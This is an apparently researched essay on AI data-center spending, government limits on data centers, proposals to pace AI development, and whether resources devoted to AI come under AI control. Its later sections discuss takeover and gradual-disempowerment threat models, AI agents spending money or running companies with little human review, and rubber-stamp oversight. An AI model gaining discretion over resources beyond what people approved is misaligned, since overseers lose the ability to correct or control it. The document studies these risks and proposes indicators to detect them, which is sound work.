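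Most of Alphabet's spending commitments are very recent. 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts them at $811 billion at the end of June, up nearly $500 billion in three months. About a quarter of that total was short-term, and the rest falls due later.

Alphabet also told investors that it had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. According to its filing, $130.5 billion of that is leases. These start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*), so a few could still be running in the 2050s.

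Alphabet might lose less than the full $924 billion it has committed if it backed out, because it could pay a cancellation fee, renegotiate, or resell what it had bought. The cost would depend heavily on whether other companies were still buying. If Alphabet alone dropped out while memory and chips were scarce, its suppliers could easily find other buyers and might release it cheaply. But they would hold Alphabet to its contracts if the whole industry stopped at once, because there would be no other buyers.

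Alphabet has also guaranteed the rent on data centers that other companies use. These guarantees grew from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion nine months later, and they last up to 15 years. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet covers the rent and can then use the space itself or sublet it. Developers like the guarantees because they can borrow on Alphabet's credit rather than that of a young company losing money. An AI company's failure also needn't close its data center, because Alphabet would be paying for the building anyway and would want to fill it.

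Alphabet warns in the *Item 1A Risk Factors* section of its annual report that a downturn could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

### What is left of $100

People can also undo an allocation by not replacing equipment when it wears out or becomes obsolete. Alphabet's figures show how long that might take. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying it expects its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter, to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years.

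Suppose Alphabet spends $100 in these proportions and then stops. If the data centers last 20 years and everything loses value at a steady rate, the value left after $t$ years is

$$V(t) = 65\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{t}{6}\right) + 35\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{t}{20}\right)$$

| Years after spending stops | Servers and networking | Data centers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $65.00 | $35.00 | $100.00 |
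| 3 | $32.50 | $29.75 | $62.25 |
| 6 | $0 | $24.50 | $24.50 |
| 12 | $0 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| 20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The 20-year life is an assumption, and it matters more in later years. After six years, the total would be $5 with a seven-year life or about $30 with a 40-year life.

These are accounting values, and the equipment might sell for far less if many companies were selling at once. A five-year-old server that is nearly worthless in the accounts may still run at full speed. Companies can also keep chips longer than planned, and better algorithms can get more out of them. So computing power would probably decline later than the accounting values in the table.

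Still, the owner of the original $100 of equipment must spend $65/6 + 35/20$, or about $12.60, every year to replace what wears out. If boards and lenders declined to replace AI chips, most of today's stock would be gone within a decade, without anyone having to seize or demolish anything. Keeping computing power requires a new decision every few years, whereas a family can hold on to farmland it owns for centuries.

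However, switching a site off for a while is expensive, because its chips have short lives and lose value whether they run or not. At $45,000 per kilowatt, the middle of the IEA's range, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $45 billion. If we divide that cost as Alphabet does, the site loses about $5.7 billion of value a year, or $650,000 an hour. Cutting its power for 88 hours a year, the upper end of what the IEA thinks grids would need, would waste about $57 million, a tiny share of the site's cost. Switching it off for six months would waste $2.8 billion, before counting any lost customers.

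### What outlasts the chips

Power plants and transmission lines last much longer than chips. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more and a transmission line for 40 or more. If a utility recovers the cost of a line evenly over 40 years, it still has 85% left to collect when the first set of servers wears out after six years. AEP Ohio's tariff commits large data centers to payments for up to 12 years, but even then 70% of the cost of such a line would remain. The IEA sees the mismatch between quickly built data centers and slow energy investment as a risk to electricity prices.

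After six years, the owner of the chips can leave at fairly low cost, but the utility and its other customers can't. A site with a working grid connection is also the easiest place to install new chips. Each new round of chips is easy to refuse in principle, but the power lines and plants built for the previous round are a reason to accept it.

Some of what remains could have other uses. A power line can supply homes and factories if it runs near them, and a gas plant can sell electricity to the grid. The chips are more specialized, though researchers could use them for weather forecasting or drug discovery. When American cryptocurrency miners looked for a better use for their sites, many chose AI, because AI companies would pay the most for the power connections that made the sites valuable. Core Scientific, which had been through bankruptcy, began converting its mines to AI data centers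 in 2024.

### Dublin's four years of limits

Several governments have already stopped data centers from connecting or being built, and Ireland's case is the best documented. By 2021 data centers used 14% of the country's metered electricity, and the grid operator, EirGrid, feared blackouts. In November 2021 the utilities regulator told grid companies to connect a data center only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator had said that a moratorium wasn't appropriate, but the law firm William Fry concludes that its criteria amounted to one. Just before Christmas, EirGrid began telling operators that new sites around Dublin would get no connections until at least 2028 (RTÉ, *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*).

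The limits lasted four years. In that time, Irish data centers nearly doubled their electricity use, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

| Year | Data centers' electricity use | Growth in a year | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% | 23% |

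Data centers accounted for 81% of the growth in Ireland's metered electricity use between 2021 and 2025. The limits applied only to new connections, and many operators already had contracts for more power than they were using, so they kept adding servers. EirGrid expects data centers' electricity use to keep rising under existing contracts until at least 2034.

The slowdown from 31% to 10% suggests that the limits eventually had an effect, though other things may have contributed. A government that stops new connections should expect to wait several years for an effect on electricity use, so it would need to act well before the grid was in trouble.

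Developers looked for ways around the limits. Business Post's *Dublin ban sees 21 new data centres planned outside city* reported plans for sites elsewhere in Ireland, although developers prefer to be near Dublin's fiber-optic cables. Others turned to gas. Eleven data centers had contracts with the gas network by June 2025, and 15 more were waiting, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Connecting those 15 would have more than tripled the peak gas demand of the first 11, but the gas network's operator had stopped signing new contracts too.

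Some projects probably left Ireland. The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024) reports the industry's view that big projects were moving elsewhere in Europe. In RTÉ's *Call for clarity on Ireland's data centre policy*, a trade group puts the lost investment at tens of billions of euros, but the group wanted the limits lifted and so had reason to overstate the loss.

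Developers bore part of the cost. The Irish Times' *Data centres costing €5.6bn have planning approval but no electricity, industry warns* (2025) reports that complaint from an industry leader. Households also paid, but for the earlier growth rather than the limits. *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, estimates that emergency gas generators cost about €1 billion and that grid upgrades added roughly €100 to the average family's bills in 2024. It also accuses developers of hoarding most of the new grid capacity.

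In December 2025 the regulator, the CRU, replaced the limits with conditions. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests. Within six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. Sites below one megavolt-ampere (about one megawatt) are exempt.

Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in court because it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels. The case opened in November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). Large companies may have lost interest in Dublin anyway. In July, The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reported that the availability of power was reshaping the market.

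### Singapore, Amsterdam and the Chinese mining ban

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when it had little land or clean energy to spare. Data centers used about 7% of its electricity in 2020. The government ended the pause in early 2022 and began choosing projects for their efficiency and economic benefit. In the first round, in 2023, it awarded only about 80 MW to four applicants, including Microsoft and a group with ByteDance. A year later it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

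Singapore kept control of its own grid, but much of the demand moved to neighboring Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had hardly any data centers before the pause and is now one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. It then had to decide whether to limit data centers too, and by late 2024 its officials were turning down nearly a third of applications, partly to protect water and power supplies.

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019 and resumed about a year later, with limits on the industry's growth and location and new efficiency standards. Operators that already had permits kept building during the pause, so it did little to slow the region's data center growth in the short run. In 2022 the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national pause on the largest sites, then allowed them only in two places in the north. Frankfurt, Paris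 and other cities were competing for the same business, but nobody can say with much confidence how many projects moved there because of the Dutch rules.

China went much further in 2021, when it closed an industry that was already running. Cryptocurrency miners use rooms full of specialized computers to earn digital coins, and Chinese miners had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin computing power that spring. In May the central government called for a crackdown. Provinces ordered mines to close within weeks, and Sichuan told its power companies to stop supplying them. A nationwide ban followed in September. The government didn't compensate the miners for their losses.

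The world's Bitcoin computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021, then recovered by the end of the year. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that by August the United States had become the largest host, with 35%, and Kazakhstan had 18%. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and cut off its miners that winter. Some mining continued in secret in China, whose estimated share was back above 20% by September. The ban is still in force, but Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had about 14% of world mining.

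This is the best evidence that a determined state can shut down a large computing industry quickly, but also that one country acting alone may do little to the worldwide total. AI data centers would be harder to move than mines. One person can carry a mining machine, whereas a single AI server rack can weigh more than a pickup truck, according to the IEA. Export controls also restrict where advanced chips may go. But companies can send their next round of spending abroad without moving anything, so a ban might push the industry out over a few years instead of a few months.

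China could also close its cryptocurrency mines because few people depended on them. The closures didn't interrupt hospitals or offices, and the government didn't want cryptocurrency to succeed. It is hard to imagine any major government taking that view of AI now.

### When investors stop first

Investors have ended bigger booms than these without a government order. In the late 1990s telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. When lenders lost confidence after 2000, many of these companies went bankrupt. By one widely quoted estimate, less than 5% of American long-distance fiber was carrying traffic.

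Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. At that price the whole business was worth about $400 million, or 3% of what it had owed. Shareholders and lenders lost almost everything, but the cables remained in place.

Investors who had paid for the network lost it in the collapse, but the fiber remained available for internet use. The new owners had paid so little that they could sell capacity cheaply, which helped video streaming and cloud computing to grow. Google was buying unused fiber by the mid-2000s. Global Crossing's network passed to Level 3 in 2011 and later to the company now called Lumen. Since 2024, Lumen has signed contracts to supply fiber for AI data centers.

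An AI crash might well go the same way. Companies with cash, perhaps including Alphabet, could buy unfinished data centers at a steep discount, and cheap computing would encourage more people to use AI. But fiber can sit unused for years and still work well, while AI chips would lose most of their value in that time, so the buyers' lasting gains would be the buildings and grid connections. For a crash to return electricity and land to other uses, a government or utility would have to be ready to claim them while prices were low.

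### What makes stopping harder with time

More people depend on AI each year. The IEA reports that major AI companies had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Many of these users could manage without AI today, with some inconvenience. It would be far harder for a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or a hospital that has stopped training them. A sudden shutdown would also break contracts with business customers as well as suppliers. Alphabet's customers have signed up for $567.7 billion of future services.

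Local governments come to rely on tax revenue from data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers provided as much as 31% of local revenue in one county with a mature market, but less than 1% in another. A county that relied on them as heavily as the first would have to raise other taxes or cut services if they closed. Counties that tax equipment also depend on companies to keep buying servers, because the taxable value of existing ones falls every year.

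The same auditors reported that as many as 1,500 people may work on a large data center at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once it is running. Construction workers therefore have a strong reason to oppose a moratorium on new data centers but little reason to oppose closing old ones. Their influence depends on a steady supply of new projects, so it could fade quickly if building slowed.

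Shareholders and lenders lose from almost any kind of stop. They include pension funds and ordinary savers, who own shares in the largest technology companies. Alphabet's sale of shares and notes in the third quarter gave still more people a financial stake. Even savers who don't favor AI for its own sake have a reason to oppose a stop, because a sharp fall in these companies' value would damage their retirement savings.

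Rivalry between states may be the hardest of these pressures to relieve, because no government can relieve it alone. A government willing to slow down if its rival did may still refuse to go first. Data center operators in Ireland warned ministers that the limits were damaging the country's reputation with foreign investors, and by the end of 2025 Ireland had a policy for connecting data centers again. Between the United States and China, the stakes include military power as well as investment.

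These pressures fit the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that refusing will get harder as dependence grows. Ireland is mildly reassuring, because its regulator could still impose demanding conditions in the new policy when data centers already used more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

### Proposals to pace AI

Limits on land and power affect AI only slowly and indirectly. Some people in the industry want governments to be able to slow development directly if necessary. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

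In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require the leading laboratories to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training that looked too dangerous. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

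The plan wouldn't directly limit capital expenditure, electricity, land or the number of chips, or cancel any of Alphabet's commitments. At their third-quarter rate, the four largest spenders would put another $140–205 billion into data centers and equipment during a single wait. But Fitzgerald treats "some serious 'pacing'" as the one thing that might keep their combined spending below a trillion dollars in 2027, and investors might pay less for chips if new models arrived more slowly.

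Leaving the chips alone also keeps the plan cheap. During a wait, a laboratory could use them to serve customers or test the new model for safety, so they wouldn't sit idle and lose value. If the plan turned out to be a mistake, it would be easier to reverse than closing data centers. But it would leave society as committed to AI as before, and perhaps more so, because companies would have extra computing power to sell in the meantime.

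David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. Rich laboratories can more easily afford assessments and resident evaluators. But the wait would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models and would give those behind them time to catch up. It would therefore be a poor way to keep competitors out, unless lawmakers set the threshold low enough to catch smaller firms too.

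Other critics worry that Chinese laboratories could catch up, because an American law wouldn't bind them. This is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort. An agreement would need a way to check that each side was complying, and an electricity meter can't show whether the AI in a data center is answering customers or designing its successor. Evaluators inside the laboratories could tell the difference, but few governments would readily let in a rival's inspectors. The law would also have to define a "much stronger" model, and the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of a model's strength.

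Others think the plan is too weak. Christiano, who wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, would have little reason to think a wait of 60 to 90 days is enough. It would give people time to look for problems, but it would end on a fixed date whether or not they had solved any. The government's power to block training might matter more, if officials were willing to use it against a company whose customers, investors and home state all wanted the next model.

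## Whether resources devoted to AI are controlled by AI

A town's vote, a canceled chip order and a power cut all stop AI through the people who own and run the machines. These measures work only while those people decide what the machines do. Millidge argued that owners could lose practical control well before they lost ownership.

### What counts as power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what people would lose if AI gained power. He takes his definition of power from Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI, where it means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Money, computers and power plants all qualify because they make almost any goal easier to reach. By this definition the AI build-out is creating a great deal of power, but the definition does not specify who has it.

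Bales separates the power to do things from power over other people. Gaining the power to do things need not cost anyone else anything. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich and also leave millions of people better able to live as they want. Even power over people can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs a team that has agreed to it. So it doesn't follow from AI's growing abilities alone that people are losing out. Someone who thinks they are has to explain how, and Bales describes three kinds of loss:

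- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization, even if individuals live well.

Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, and he set gradual disempowerment aside. His categories still help classify the possible effects of ordinary investment.

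Domination is the hardest of the three to achieve through an allocation of resources, because electricity alone doesn't give an AI command over anyone. The AI would also have to direct people's work or control something they couldn't do without. Bales adds that AI would have reason to dominate people only while it was strong enough to do so and still had something to gain from their labor or fear from their resistance.

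Allocating resources to AI could incapacitate people even if AI controlled nothing. A family that can't afford electricity is cold whether it was outbid by an AI or by Amazon. Higher bills in the PJM region are a very mild example. Bales thinks severe incapacitation would most likely come from AI with goals so broad that no amount of resources would be enough. But he notes that many systems with modest needs could together have the same effect, as locusts do, and so could data centers that people own.

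Disenfranchisement is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way. People might live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Duvenaud's fast-growing machine economy would be a smaller version of this on Earth. Disenfranchisement depends on the share of resources that AI directs. If Amazon's managers directed half of the world's electricity, nearly everyone outside Amazon might be disenfranchised, but humanity would not be, because the managers are human.

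*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Resources alone don't give people control in this sense, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. People can also lose control without AI gaining any. If a hospital relied on scheduling software that nobody understood, and the software failed, the hospital would lose control of its operating rooms but nothing else would gain it, so the loss wouldn't appear in a list of what AI controls.

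### Four degrees of control

"Devoted to AI" can mean at least four things.

| Degree | Example | Who can redirect the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Built for AI | A data center full of AI chips | The owner |
| Used by AI on instruction | An AI runs an experiment that a researcher described | The person who gave the instruction |
| Spent by AI at its own discretion | An AI with a budget of chip time picks the experiments | The AI, until a person withdraws the budget |
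| Owned by AI or legally protected for it | A company whose assets no person has a claim to | The AI, unless the law changes or someone breaks it |

Nearly all the money, electricity and land in the earlier sections counts as devoted to AI. Much of it goes to work people asked for, such as answering a question or writing a program.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments, apart from how well it writes code, by splitting the work between two AI systems. The split also separates using discretion from following instructions. The Researcher gets a problem in AI development and 40 hours on one H100 chip. It describes an experiment in words, and the Coder, which is always the same model, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next, and it can cancel an experiment that is still running. This continues until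 the chip time runs out or 120 hours have passed.

The same setup worked for people. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same Coder and the same budgets. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. If $C(s)$ is the chip time needed to reach a score $s$, a model's multiplier is

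$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever did worse. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A multiplier of 2.3 means getting as far in about 17 hours of chip time as the expert got in 40. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did.

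The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, ignoring how much chip time they used, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI is therefore improving much faster at saving chip time than at getting better final results.

This is good evidence that laboratories have a motive to let AI choose their experiments. Chips are scarce, and a laboratory that did this might get twice as much out of each one. Competition could then push laboratories to hand over more of these choices, as in the gradual disempowerment argument. But people chose the problem, the scoring method and the budget, and they deliberately picked tasks that were easy to check. The budget was also only 40 hours on an H100, which costs $120 at $3 an hour.

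AI seems to be worse at choosing its own direction. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors rated 194 of the outcomes as sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down. A laboratory would therefore gain less from letting AI set its research agenda, at least by this measure, which relies on AI judges and on experiments lasting 45 minutes or less.

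### AI systems with money to spend

Some AI agents can already pay for things. With the payment system x402, a client can let an agent buy data one request at a time, and the agent can't take back a payment once it has settled. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 model configurations on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases.

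An agent this easy to overcharge gives clients a reason to keep spending limits low for now. But the test also shows a problem that better agents may not solve. An agent that buys information controls both the client's money and the evidence the client sees. To check a purchase, the client needs the seller's terms, the payment record, the data and the final answer, and few clients will want to look at all of that for every small payment.

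*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge, and hires the employees. Luna therefore has some power over people. Whether that could ever amount to domination depends partly on which of two views mentioned by Bales is right. One is that power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. The other is that it isn't domination if the person does benefit, as a willing employee presumably does.

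Automated decisions are not new. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. Nobody seems to publish the total money or chip time that AI systems now spend at their own discretion. The known examples are small, and people set the limits in each of them.

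### Whether AI may own property

No AI system can currently own anything by law, and several American states have passed or proposed laws to keep it that way. A section of the Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), bars government bodies in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, as well as for land, weather and plants. Idaho and North Dakota passed such laws earlier. By June 2026 at least nine legislatures had passed or considered laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House had approved its bill by 94 votes to 2. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

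Ohio's bill deals most directly with resources. Under it, an AI system could not own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in spring 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

Delaware, by contrast, may let AI agents control property through a company. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, have proposed a new kind of business called the artificial intelligence company, which an AI agent would manage day to day. They explained in *Fortune* (2026) that the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the program and Nay's firm is building it. The bill was still a draft on November 19.

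The AI agent would have discretion over resources, but a person or an ordinary corporation would still own them. The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each AI company a single member, who must keep it supplied with capital and is entitled to its profits. One AI company can't be the member of another, which rules out a chain of them with no person at the end. Applicants must swear that they can shut their agent down, and the trial ends after 30 months.

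But the member can be a Delaware corporation, so the nearest person could be several companies away. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but a director can sign whatever the AI proposes.

Laws against AI personhood don't address that possibility. Nay coauthored a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company already. An ordinary company is a legal person, and its owners can follow an AI's advice on everything. Utah's law bars an AI from being a legal person but doesn't, on its face, prevent that arrangement. Ohio's ban on AI holding leadership positions would come closer to preventing it, though a human chief executive could still approve all of the AI's decisions without reading them.

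*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting AI personhood would be disastrous, partly because of what machine corporations could do, and that natural persons should stay in control. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks the state bans are too absolute because none of them expires or allows for new scientific evidence. He suggests that such bans expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. A ban like that would still keep AI from owning property today, but it would give the industry a scheduled chance to have the ban dropped, perhaps when more people depended on AI.

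AI could also gain something like property rights without any change in the law. Raymond Douglas, who worked with Kulveit and colleagues on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests studying what it would look like if AI systems had property rights in practice as well as on paper. For example, if nobody dares switch off a data center because a city's hospitals depend on it, the AI running there has some of the protection that ownership would give it, even though a company legally owns the data center.

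### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Most readily available figures measure how much people use AI. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such figures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, if everyone has AI write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews with users, and asking whether people can still predict what a system will do.

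Having more options doesn't necessarily mean having more power either. Someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons hasn't gained much power. The post's most practical suggestion is to test for rubber-stamping by sending the person who supervises an AI some decisions that ought to be stopped and checking whether that person stops them.

In a May 2025 list of research projects, Douglas asks which features of the world could serve as indicators, how to forecast them and how to account for important things that nobody can measure. He also asks how to present the results to governments, which might have reasons to want citizens to have less influence. He said this was the project he most wished he could do himself, but he was not working on it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* has since set out to collect such indicators in one place.

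The largest actual measurement concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. People are disempowered, in the paper's definition, to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Relying on AI or losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

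A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the ratings mostly cover the potential for disempowerment. The model separately checked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written.

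| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

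The rates are low, but they may miss people who regret taking the AI's advice and never go back to tell it. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also approved of conversations with this potential more often than average. A company that trained its models on such approval could unintentionally make them more disempowering, and its customers might prefer the result.

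This study can't show whether institutions are losing control. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and looked the safest. But a software team that could no longer check its AI's code would also look safe, as long as the engineers' beliefs were accurate and they got the programs they wanted.

### What energy, land and spending figures miss

A data center's cost, land area and energy use don't show whether people or an AI control its computing power. In one of two identical one-gigawatt data centers, engineers might decide which jobs the chips run. In the other, an AI might decide, with engineers approving its plan every week without reading it. Each would still cost about $45 billion, cover the same land and use about 6 TWh a year.

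Important decisions can also take very little electricity. An attempt at TasteVal that used its whole budget would take roughly as much electricity as an American home uses in two days. An AI that chose the experiments for an entire laboratory might use far less electricity than the experiments.

People who track the build-out have a good reply, which is that AI can't control what nobody has built. Write $R$ for the resources devoted to AI and $d$ for the fraction that AI systems can redirect without a person's approval. The amount under AI's discretion is then

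$$D = R \times d$$

$R$ takes years to grow, but a company can raise $d$ in an afternoon by changing an agent's spending limit. If $d$ rose from 1% to 50%, $D$ would grow fiftyfold even if nothing new were built. Energy and spending figures therefore give an upper bound on how much AI could come to control. The higher that bound is when companies start to delegate, the more they can hand over before anyone reacts.

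The reply is also right about dependence. A company can lower a spending limit as quickly as it raised it, but only if someone can still do or judge the work.

But a large $R$ is consistent with both views. While $d$ is small, the build-out mostly adds to the power of the people who own it, as we would expect from Davidson's argument from ownership. We can't tell which view is right from growth in gigawatts unless somebody also measures who directs them.

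### Indicators to watch

The following would help to separate the two views, and people could observe all of them in principle.

| Indicator | Favors the view that people keep control | Favors the view that power passes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total that a company's AI systems can commit without a person's approval, as a share of its budget | It stays small, or people cut it after mistakes | It keeps rising, and nobody can cut it without falling behind |
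| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Most of them | Few, and fewer each year |
| Time an organization needs to resume work with its AI switched off | Days, and no longer than last year | It lengthens, or nobody will risk the test |
| Profits of companies that AI manages | Owners receive them or vote on how to reinvest them | The companies reinvest a growing share without a vote |
| Property law | A person has a claim on every AI-run company and can close it | AI can own assets, or the law protects an AI-run company from closure |
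| Decisions in places that already depend on data centers | Some refuse new sites or set demanding terms | None refuse, whatever their voters want |

The table leaves out how often people approve an AI's decisions, because that figure barely distinguishes careful reviewers from those who approve everything unread. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer approves about 99% of its decisions, and one who never reads them approves 100%. A test with 30 planted errors can tell them apart with little effort. A reviewer who catches just one error in ten has about a 4% chance of missing all 30, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$.

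One reader of the forum post objected that planting errors reveals only the failures that testers expect. An employee may also notice a real problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for an answer. So a test should also record what the organization does after a reviewer reports a problem.

Companies could game some of these measures, as Douglas also warns. A firm could report a limit of $100 per purchase but let its agent make a million purchases, so the first indicator uses a total. Douglas expects legal barriers to fail in the long run but thinks they are crucial in the short term.

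Only the last row is about whether most people have any influence. The first five could all have good readings in a country where a few owners kept perfect control of their AI systems and nobody else had a say. Reviewers there might catch every planted error, and owners might receive every dollar of profit.

The public can already follow changes in the law and the decisions of local governments. Companies hold most of the other information, and independent evaluators working inside them could collect some of it. If Delaware adopted its draft, each AI-run company would have to keep a log of its activities. These logs could become the first systematic record of how AI uses property, but Quinn reports that under the draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that regulators receive.
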